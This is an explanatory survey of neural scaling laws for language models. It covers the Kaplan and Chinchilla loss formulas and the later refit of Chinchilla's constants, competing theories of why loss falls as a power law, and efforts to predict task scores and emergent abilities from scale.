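# Neural scaling laws: explaining and predicting how foundation models improve with scale

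## The laws for training loss, from Kaplan to Chinchilla and its corrections

Neural scaling laws describe how a neural network's prediction error falls as the network grows, trains on more data and uses more computing power. For language models, the error falls so smoothly that a developer can train a set of small models, fit a line to the results, and estimate how well a model trained with hundreds of times more computing power will predict text. This raises the question of why the error follows a power law rather than another curve. It also raises the question of whether developers can forecast more than a model's error at predicting text before they train it, such as whether it will pass an exam or write a working program.

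Researchers discussed both questions at ICLR, a large yearly machine-learning conference, in the 2023 workshop *Mathematical and Empirical Understanding of Foundation Models (ME-FoMo)* and its second edition in 2024. A foundation model is trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The 2023 programme included an invited talk by the physicist and Google Brain researcher Yasaman Bahri, *Understanding Neural Scaling Laws*, and the 2024 organizers wrote that understanding of these models "lags far behind" their performance. The organizers of *High Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, a 2026 ICML workshop, still describe the theory of scaling as incomplete, and the organizers of *Scientific Understanding of Foundation Models*, an October 2026 workshop, scheduled a panel on whether scaling laws are enough for predictive understanding.

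### Loss, scale and power laws

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it processes a large amount of text, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each point. The resulting model is called a base model. A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95, which is close to the losses of large models from 2022. This loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

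Three numbers describe scale. N is the number of parameters in the model, the values that training sets. D is the number of training tokens. C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. C is roughly 6ND because, for each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

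In a power law, one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another. Suppose the loss were 8/N^0.5, with N in millions of parameters. A model with 1 million parameters would have a loss of 8, one with 4 million a loss of 4, and one with 16 million a loss of 2. The exponent, 0.5, sets how fast the loss falls, and the coefficient, 8, sets its level. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss would take about a thousand times as many parameters, instead of four times as many. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to recognize and tempts people to extend it beyond the data.

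A real model's loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know for certain which word follows "she opened the". The lowest possible loss is called the irreducible loss, and any loss above it is the excess loss. A model is compute-optimal if its N and D give the lowest loss achievable for a fixed C.

### Kaplan's three laws

Before large language models, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) had already found that error followed power laws across machine translation, language modeling, image processing and speech recognition. In their paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they noted that no theory yet explained the exponents.

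Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied language far more systematically. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers, the network design behind modern language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Each of their three laws covers the case where the other resources do not hold the model back:

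- for parameters, L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- for data, L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- for compute, L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 operations)

The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, but the exponents are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving it would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

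Kaplan and colleagues' result on how to divide compute between model size and data influenced spending. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the data only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd beside the scaling laws themselves, since data has the larger exponent. The advice comes from a separate fit to the models' learning curves, in which the loss is the sum of a model-size term with an exponent of 0.077 and a training-time term with an exponent of 0.76. The training-time term shrinks ten times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so it soon stops being the bottleneck, and extra compute lowers the loss more when it goes into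 a bigger model. On this account, it is efficient to stop training while the loss is still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach.

Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was also trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.1 per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 per parameter.

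Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws must eventually fail, because they predict that loss keeps falling toward zero. The laws also contradict one another at large scale. Data grows so slowly under the 0.73 rule that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two predictions cross near 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten. In January 2020 that point seemed many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher, a 2021 model, used about two thirds of that compute. Kaplan and colleagues also admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of why loss followed any of these power laws. Researchers have since proposed several rival theories, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the question as unsettled.

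### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind revisited the question of how to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best allocation.

In the envelope method they trained each model size for four different lengths of time, laid all the loss curves over one another, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In the fixed-budget method they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Models that are too small do badly at a given budget, and so do models that are too large and have seen too little text, so the losses form a valley, and a parabola through the points locates the bottom. In the formula method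 they fitted one equation to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, even with unlimited data, and B/D^β is the loss added by a limited amount of training. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The formula gives the best split of a fixed compute budget between N and D. Since C is about 6ND, raising N at a fixed C means cutting D by the same factor. The loss is lowest when a small increase in N lowers the parameter term by as much as the matching cut in D raises the data term, which happens when α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. Solving for N gives a power law in C with exponent β/(α+β).

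The envelope method gave an exponent of 0.50 for N, the fixed-budget method gave 0.49 and the formula method gave 0.46. Parameters and data should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. This meant that the large models of the day were much too big for their compute budgets.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. Their formula gives:

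- Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94
- Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99

Gopher's extra 210 billion parameters lower its loss by 0.03, and its shorter training raises it by 0.09. The net difference of just under 0.06 means that Chinchilla gives the right token about 6% more probability (as a geometric average). This small difference went with a clear advantage in practice. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks.

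This result strongly supported the law, but only at a single point. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that Chinchilla and Gopher were their only comparable runs at large scale. In one smaller comparison, at 10^21 operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model of the size they recommended performed better than a 4.7-billion-parameter model of the size given by Kaplan's rule. They also saw the frontier of best models bend slightly at high compute, which suggests that the ideal models may be even smaller than they recommended.

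### The refit

Outside researchers found a flaw in the formula method. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the size, compute and loss of individual runs from the position and color of each dot in one of the original Chinchilla paper's plots. They fitted the same equation to 240 of these runs and got different constants: E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

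One clue to the error was the precision of the original result. Hoffmann and colleagues had given the formula method's exponent for N a range of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would need some 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. The routine that searches for the best-fitting constants had stopped early because the code averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which the DeepMind team confirmed. The paper also rounded the fitted data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

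The corrected constants change the worked example in an instructive way:

- Chinchilla: 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97
- Gopher: 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.00

Chinchilla is still ahead, but by about half the earlier margin. Under the old constants, its data term multiplied by β was much larger than its parameter term multiplied by α, so the formula implied that even Chinchilla had too many parameters. The optimal ratio under those constants was about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind used 20. Under the new constants, the two weighted terms are almost equal (0.028 and 0.027). The formula method now agrees with the envelope and fixed-budget methods, with an exponent for N of 0.51 and an optimal ratio of around 20.

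The refit also raised the estimated floor from 1.69 to 1.82, a shift larger than the predicted difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla's predicted loss above the floor is 0.25 with the old constants and 0.16 with the new ones. The floor is extrapolated from models with losses well above it, so any claim about how much improvement remains is uncertain too. The refit has weaknesses of its own. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half the estimate, and Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very little data per parameter, whose losses the formula does not capture.

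### Why Kaplan's answer was different

The larger disagreement, between exponents of 0.73 and 0.50, remained, and its effect grows with compute. A million-fold increase in compute makes the model about 24,000 times larger under Kaplan's rule and 1,000 times larger under Chinchilla's.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate for the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues, a sensible explanation that later experiments mostly refuted. The learning rate controls how far a model adjusts its parameters after each batch of text, and models usually end up better if it shrinks towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, before the rate had come down, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

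Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a more mundane cause of the discrepancy in how Kaplan's team counted parameters. A language model contains a large table, the embedding, with a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this table out of the parameter count, N, because the curves for deep and shallow networks then fell on one line. The omission makes little difference in a big model, but the table can be most of a small one. By Pearce and Song's fit, it holds half of all parameters when the rest of the model has about 10 million. Doubling a network's width and depth doubles the table but multiplies the other parameters by eight, so leaving the table out makes small models seem to grow much faster than they do.

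Pearce and Song showed that this is enough to turn Chinchilla's answer into something close to Kaplan's. They rewrote Chinchilla's formula without the embedding parameters, simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range of sizes, and fitted a power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They then trained five small models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding. Much the same correction partly explains why Kaplan's loss falls with compute only as C^−0.057, while Chinchilla's excess loss falls roughly as C^−0.16 to C^−0.18. The lack of a loss floor in Kaplan's formula also contributes to that gap.

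In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's procedure and then corrected it one step at a time. They used two collections of web text and more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent for N after each step.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
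| Kaplan's procedure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw figure was 0.88. The better-known 0.73 includes a correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its weights.

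The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Kaplan's models it probably shared its weights with the embedding, so leaving out the embedding also left out the last layer. Looking up a row in the embedding takes almost no compute, but the last layer multiplies by the whole table for every token. Omitting the last layer understates the compute by about 10% for the largest models in the experiment and by about 90% for the smallest.

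Warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For small models, that is at least as long as an entire ideal training run. To finish warmup, these models had to train on more text than was efficient, which inflated the best D at small budgets and made the best N appear to rise steeply as budgets grew. The batch size caused a similar problem, because at half a million tokens per batch, an efficient small run allowed only a few hundred weight updates.

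Matching the learning-rate decay schedule to the length of the run, the remedy Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, changed the exponent by only 0.03. The final set-up reaches Chinchilla's result without any decay. Pearce and Song found a similarly small effect in their small-scale experiments, where switching from Kaplan's schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49.

Porian and colleagues give the fuller explanation. Their experiments used about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's, and the counting error accounts for less than half of the gap they found between Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's. Pearce and Song had a smaller gap to explain because their simulation gives an exponent near 0.73, the figure that Kaplan's team had already adjusted for batch size. Both papers put the counting error first, and both side with Chinchilla. All of these faults shrink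 as models grow, which is a problem because scaling laws are meant to predict large models from small ones.

Equal scaling has held up since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested Chinchilla's methods under a range of perturbations and confirmed the guidance. The exact exponent varies somewhat with the text: Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50 on a second web collection and 0.53 on computer code. A 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues, cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), also reports systematic biases in the parabolas used in the fixed-budget method.

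### Training past the optimum

Few developers now aim for 20 tokens per parameter in a model that many people will use. A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but this definition ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, so a smaller model needs proportionally less compute. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that, for this reason, it makes sense to train a model smaller than the optimum.

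Under the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half the size of Chinchilla, would reach the same loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 tokens per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but it would then use half as much compute for every token it reads or writes. This saving would make up for the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, which a service that handles a hundred billion tokens a day would reach in under a month.

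In 2024, Porian and colleagues described training beyond the optimum as increasingly common, citing examples such as Meta's Llama models and Mistral 7B. That year, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 far past the optimum, on about 15 trillion tokens, or close to 1,900 per parameter.

Runs like that lie far outside the range where DeepMind fitted its formula, and the form of the equation starts to matter there. Chinchilla's formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In the joint formula from Kaplan's 2020 paper, N and D interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines that interaction with Chinchilla's exponents. On the full Farseer collection of training runs, its error is about a third of the Chinchilla formula's for models larger than those in the fit, and a little under half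 for training longer than in the fit. Most of that advantage disappears when model size and training length both go far beyond the fitted range.

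## Why loss follows a power law: the competing theories

The Chinchilla formula describes how loss falls with scale, but it does not explain why the loss follows a power law or why both exponents are around a third. The cause matters to developers, who might improve the exponents by choosing different training text if the text determines them, but would need a new network design if the design does. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, listed the question as open and counted at least three explanations. Researchers added two more in 2026, which contradict each other.

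### Dividing up a surface

Kaplan, the first author of OpenAI's scaling study, also helped to produce an early explanation. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, started from the fact that real data fill very little of the space available to them. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but most points in that space look like static. If d numbers are enough to describe the realistic images, those images lie on a d-dimensional surface, the data manifold. The network has to approximate an unknown function on this surface:

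1. With N parameters, it can divide the surface into roughly N regions and fit a simple function in each.
2. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, so the width s shrinks as N^(−1/d).
3. Many networks fit a flat piece in each region, which leaves an error proportional to s².
4. The excess loss grows as the square of that error, or s⁴. This holds for cross-entropy as well as for squared error.

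The excess loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d). Halving it would take twice as many parameters on a 4-dimensional surface and about a thousand times as many on a 40-dimensional one. The theory also explains why the power law lasts so long, since each doubling of resolution requires a model 2^d times as large.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks that depended on 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between each point in a student's last hidden layer and its nearest neighbors. The measured d matched 4/α closely, and an image classifier also fitted this relation well. When a teacher added together functions of separate inputs, the exponent followed the largest of the functions' dimensions instead of their total, as the theory predicts.

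For language models, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 under the theory, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a small GPT-2 model. This result falls well short of confirming the theory, but it does not refute it, because 4/d is only a minimum and the exponent can be larger when the data has simple structure.

The dimension of language data is hard to measure. The nearest-neighbor method is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions, and above that it usually underestimates. A transformer mixes information from many tokens across its layers, so no single layer has to contain the whole surface. The result also depends on which points are compared. The last tokens of 10,000 different texts gave the figure of more than 90, while 1,024 tokens from one passage gave about 7. Later work on the exponent has made the mismatch worse. Kaplan's 0.076 comes from a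 fit without a loss floor, and Chinchilla's refitted exponent of 0.35 would imply only 11 or 12 dimensions.

### Four regimes

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument from model size to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. The distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the same reasoning gives an exponent of about 4/d for data. This scaling, which they called resolution-limited, applies when the resource that grows is the bottleneck.

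Scaling is variance-limited when the resource held fixed is the bottleneck. For example, as a small model trains on more data, its loss approaches the best that a model of its size can reach, and the remaining gap comes from chance differences between training sets. The variance of an average over D examples is proportional to 1/D, and the gap shrinks at the same rate. A similar argument applies to a very wide network with a small dataset.

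| What grows | The other resource | Regime | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Small, fixed model | Variance-limited | Gap shrinks as 1/D |
| Data | Very large model | Resolution-limited | Loss falls as D^(−4/d) |
| Model | Small, fixed dataset | Variance-limited | Gap shrinks as 1/width |
| Model | Very large dataset | Resolution-limited | Loss falls as N^(−4/d) |

The experiments support the variance-limited predictions best. Exponents were close to 1 across several architectures and datasets, both for models with about a thousand parameters and far more examples and for very wide networks with about a hundred examples. Teacher-student experiments confirmed the predicted exponent of 4/d for the resolution-limited regimes, but the relation was less clear on standard image datasets. Merging the 100 categories of an image dataset into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding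 noise to the images changed it a lot. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the inputs than on the task.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) corrects the earlier account by showing that the two kinds of scaling occur together. The bottleneck resource has the resolution-limited exponent, and the other resource has an exponent of 1. For language models, the exponents that need explaining are the resolution-limited ones.

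Bahri and colleagues also calculated those exponents in linear models, which combine a fixed set of features. Suppose the i-th most important feature contributes in proportion to i^−(1+a), and a model trained on D examples captures roughly the first D features. The features it misses add up to a loss proportional to D^(−a). Limiting the number of parameters instead gives the same exponent, which agrees with the nearly equal exponents in the Chinchilla refit. But a language model learns its own features, and the calculation derives the power law in the loss from an assumed power law in the data.

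### Skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied similar arithmetic to skills. They supposed that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or ability, which they called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. If the k-th skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α), a model that has learned the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to n^(−α). If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the exponent for N is α. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the rarer ones need much more text, and the exponent for data is only α/(1+α).

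They built an artificial task to match, with 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. In a small language model from the open Pythia family, they grouped 10,000 correctly predicted tokens by the parameters each prediction relied on. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2.

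That agreement is weak evidence, and the loss on most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes instead of dropping at a single size. The predicted relation between the exponents also fits the refitted Chinchilla exponents less well than the original ones. The original parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the published 0.28. The refitted parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, well below the refitted value of 0.37.

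### A power law without one in the data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data do not. They connected about 8,000 nodes at random with about 50,000 links, generated random walks along the links, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node. Nothing in these data follows a power law. The nodes have similar numbers of links, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially. The loss still followed a power law, which fitted it far better than an exponential curve did.

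They then trained the same kind of model on a series of datasets, each closer to real text than the last. The simplest reproduced only how often one token follows another. Small transformers generated the intermediate ones.

| Training data | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from token-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
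| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

This rules out the strongest version of the data-based view, in which a power law in the loss always requires one in the data. A weaker version could still be true, because the exponents changed as the data did. The scaling with data is also less surprising than it looks, because simply counting how often each node follows another gives an excess loss that falls as 1/D, matching the variance-limited exponent of 1. The much smaller exponents for language still need explaining.

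Barkeshli and colleagues also weakened some of the evidence for earlier theories. Text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious smooth surface to divide up. Michaud and colleagues had fitted the Pythia losses without a floor, and including one nearly doubles the exponent. This would move the predicted slope for the groups of tokens to about −1.16, closer to the measured value, but the measurement is too rough to distinguish between the old and new predictions.

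### Calculating the exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) presented the first theory to calculate the exponent of a real language model from measurements of its training text. The theory applies to models limited by data rather than by parameters or compute. They argue that more data mainly lets a model use more distant context.

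The calculation needs two measurements. One is how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. They found that it falls as n^(−β), where this β has nothing to do with the β in the Chinchilla formula. The other is how fast the next token becomes more predictable as a reader sees more context. The remaining uncertainty, or entropy, falls toward its limit as n^(−γ). The exponent follows in three steps:

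1. In a sample of D tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about D^(−1/2). A model can learn from a real correlation only if it is stronger than this noise.
2. Setting n^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest usable context, which grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. If the model quickly makes good use of everything within that distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that a longer context would remove. Putting the usable context into n^(−γ) gives a loss that falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

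The predicted data exponent is therefore γ/(2β), with no free parameters. TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, has γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, so its predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much text would extend the usable context 3.7-fold and cut the excess loss by 35%. WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives 0.141.

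Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on both collections and LLaMA-style ones on TinyStories. The losses fell at close to the predicted rates. In a more demanding test, they measured the loss separately for each context length. The theory predicts how much data a model needs before it can use context of a given length, and when they rescaled the loss curves by these amounts, the curves nearly coincided.

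The measurement of γ depends partly on the models. Nobody can count every possible long context, so the team estimated the uncertainty from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ does describe the text. A larger question is whether the theory holds at scale, because the usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than a hundred thousand at once.

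### Exponents fixed by the network

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take the opposite view. They argue that general features of transformers fix the exponents, and that the data affect only the coefficients. Their formula has a term for training time t, one for the network's width m (how many numbers represent each token) and one for its depth ℓ (how many layers it has):

L = L₀ + c_t/t^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

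Here t is the number of training steps, weighted by the learning rate. In a single pass through the data, t grows roughly in proportion to D, so the data exponent is also 1/3.

The width term comes from superposition. A model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap and interfere. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, and the loss from this interference shrinks at the same rate. The depth term comes from averaging across layers. If many layers make similar small corrections with independent errors, the squared error of their average falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.

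The time term needs a longer argument, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, worked out. A model scores every possible next token, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To give one token nearly all the probability, the scores must be far apart. Let s be their typical spread:

1. Once the model ranks the tokens well, most of its remaining error comes from contexts where the top two scores are nearly tied. The share of such contexts shrinks as 1/s, and so does the excess loss.
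2. The slope of the loss with respect to s therefore shrinks as 1/s². Training changes s in proportion to this slope, so progress slows down as s grows.
3. If s grows at a rate proportional to 1/s², then s³ grows in proportion to t. The spread grows as t^(1/3) and the excess loss falls as t^(−1/3).

A one-layer network trained on random inputs followed this law when its targets were sharply peaked, but its loss fell much faster when the targets were nearly flat. The Pythia models also had time exponents close to 1/3, but the spread of their output scores stopped growing while the loss kept falling.

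Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, proposed that the slowdown occurs instead in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select relevant earlier tokens. These heads also use a softmax, and in some of them the spread kept growing at about the predicted rate. A small model trained in a way that bypassed the output softmax still followed a 1/3 law. The theory can accommodate this change because any softmax that must learn peaked distributions gives the same exponent. This generality is attractive, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

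### From width and depth to compute

The laws for model size and compute follow from the formula. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, so widening it by 1% at a fixed N means making it about 2% shallower. The loss is lowest when the width term is twice the depth term, which fixes the ratio of m to ℓ. Width and depth therefore grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3).

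For compute, the formula becomes L₀ + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3). Because the exponents are equal, the best N and D both grow as C^(1/2), which is Chinchilla's rule. Each term then falls as C^(−1/6), so halving the excess loss takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much compute. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a similar figure, about 50.

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three families of models. For Pythia, the time term fits well across all eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They acknowledge that the evidence on width and depth is weaker because the family covers a limited range of sizes, and this part of the fit uses only six models to estimate three constants. The reconstructed Chinchilla runs cover more shapes and are consistent with all three terms once the least-trained runs are left out. Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, although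 ratios from 20 to 180 raise the excess loss by less than 5%. The Farseer models keep width proportional to depth, so they can't be used to separate those two terms, but they are consistent with the 1/3 laws for N and D and the 1/6 law for compute.

These fits held the exponents at their theoretical values and adjusted only the coefficients. Earlier fits with free exponents also worked well, but other methods give more varied results. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size, most of the data exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41.

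### Does the text change the exponent?

The two 2026 theories disagree about what happens when the statistics of the text change. Under Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, different deep networks can share an exponent on the same text, but the exponent changes if the text has a different γ or β. Under Liu and Gore's theory, a new text changes the coefficient and leaves the exponent at 1/3. Ten times as much data would then cut the data part of the excess loss by 54%, compared with 35% for TinyStories and 28% for WikiText under Cagnetta and colleagues' theory.

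Liu and Gore suggest that each theory may describe a different stage of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the 1/3 law applies. In their paper on attention, Liu and colleagues also object that Cagnetta's data analysis ignores the irreducible loss. Leaving out the irreducible loss lowers a fitted exponent. Here it could lower both γ and the measured data exponent, so the two might agree even if both were too small.

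Neither side has yet shown how the exponent behaves when only the text changes. The predicted exponents for TinyStories and WikiText, 0.185 ± 0.013 and 0.141 ± 0.025, are only about 1.6 standard errors apart. Liu and Gore compare three families that differ in several ways at once, and leave controlled changes to the data for future work. The random-graph study comes closest to changing only the text, and its exponents did change with the data. But its simplified texts are much less predictable than real ones, with an estimated loss floor of 5.4 for the token-pair text against 3.2 for web text. They may therefore fall outside the peaked regime in which Liu and Gore expect the exponent to stay fixed.

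## Predicting task performance from scale

Developers can forecast a model's loss without knowing why it follows a power law. They care more about what the model will be able to do, and forecasting that usually takes two steps. The first step predicts the loss from compute, with a formula such as Chinchilla's. The second predicts the score on a downstream task, such as an exam that the model takes after pretraining, from the loss. A common choice for the second step is a logistic curve, which has the shape of an S:

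accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half that gain, and k sets the steepness of the curve.

Predicting task scores from loss has an advantage over predicting them directly from compute. As Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, scores have a noisy relationship with compute, but models that reach the same loss with different sizes and amounts of data tend to get similar scores. Some models with equal loss still differ in ability.

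The second step is the weaker one. On a hypothetical four-choice exam with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 2 and k = 10, a model with a loss of 2.5 scores 25.5%, barely better than guessing, and one with a loss of 2.0 scores 62.5%. If every small model has a loss above 2.5, their scores give almost no information about where the curve will rise. Near the middle of the rise, an error of only 0.03 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by almost 6 points. The curve can be this steep on real exams. Chinchilla and Gopher differ by 0.03 to 0.06 in predicted loss and by 7.6 points on MMLU.

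### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed flat over a wide range of scale and then rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

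Such a jump can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance. Performance also depends on factors other than scale. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size had not, possibly because it had better training data.

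Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole-answer accuracy |
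|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The largest improvement in per-token accuracy, from 0.5 to 0.9, takes the model from almost never answering correctly to answering correctly a third of the time. The next improvement is much smaller but raises that to 90%. The weakest model would usually score zero on a 100-question test, so the test would not show the slow progress it had made. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens are not independent, but the simplified model matches the published curves well.

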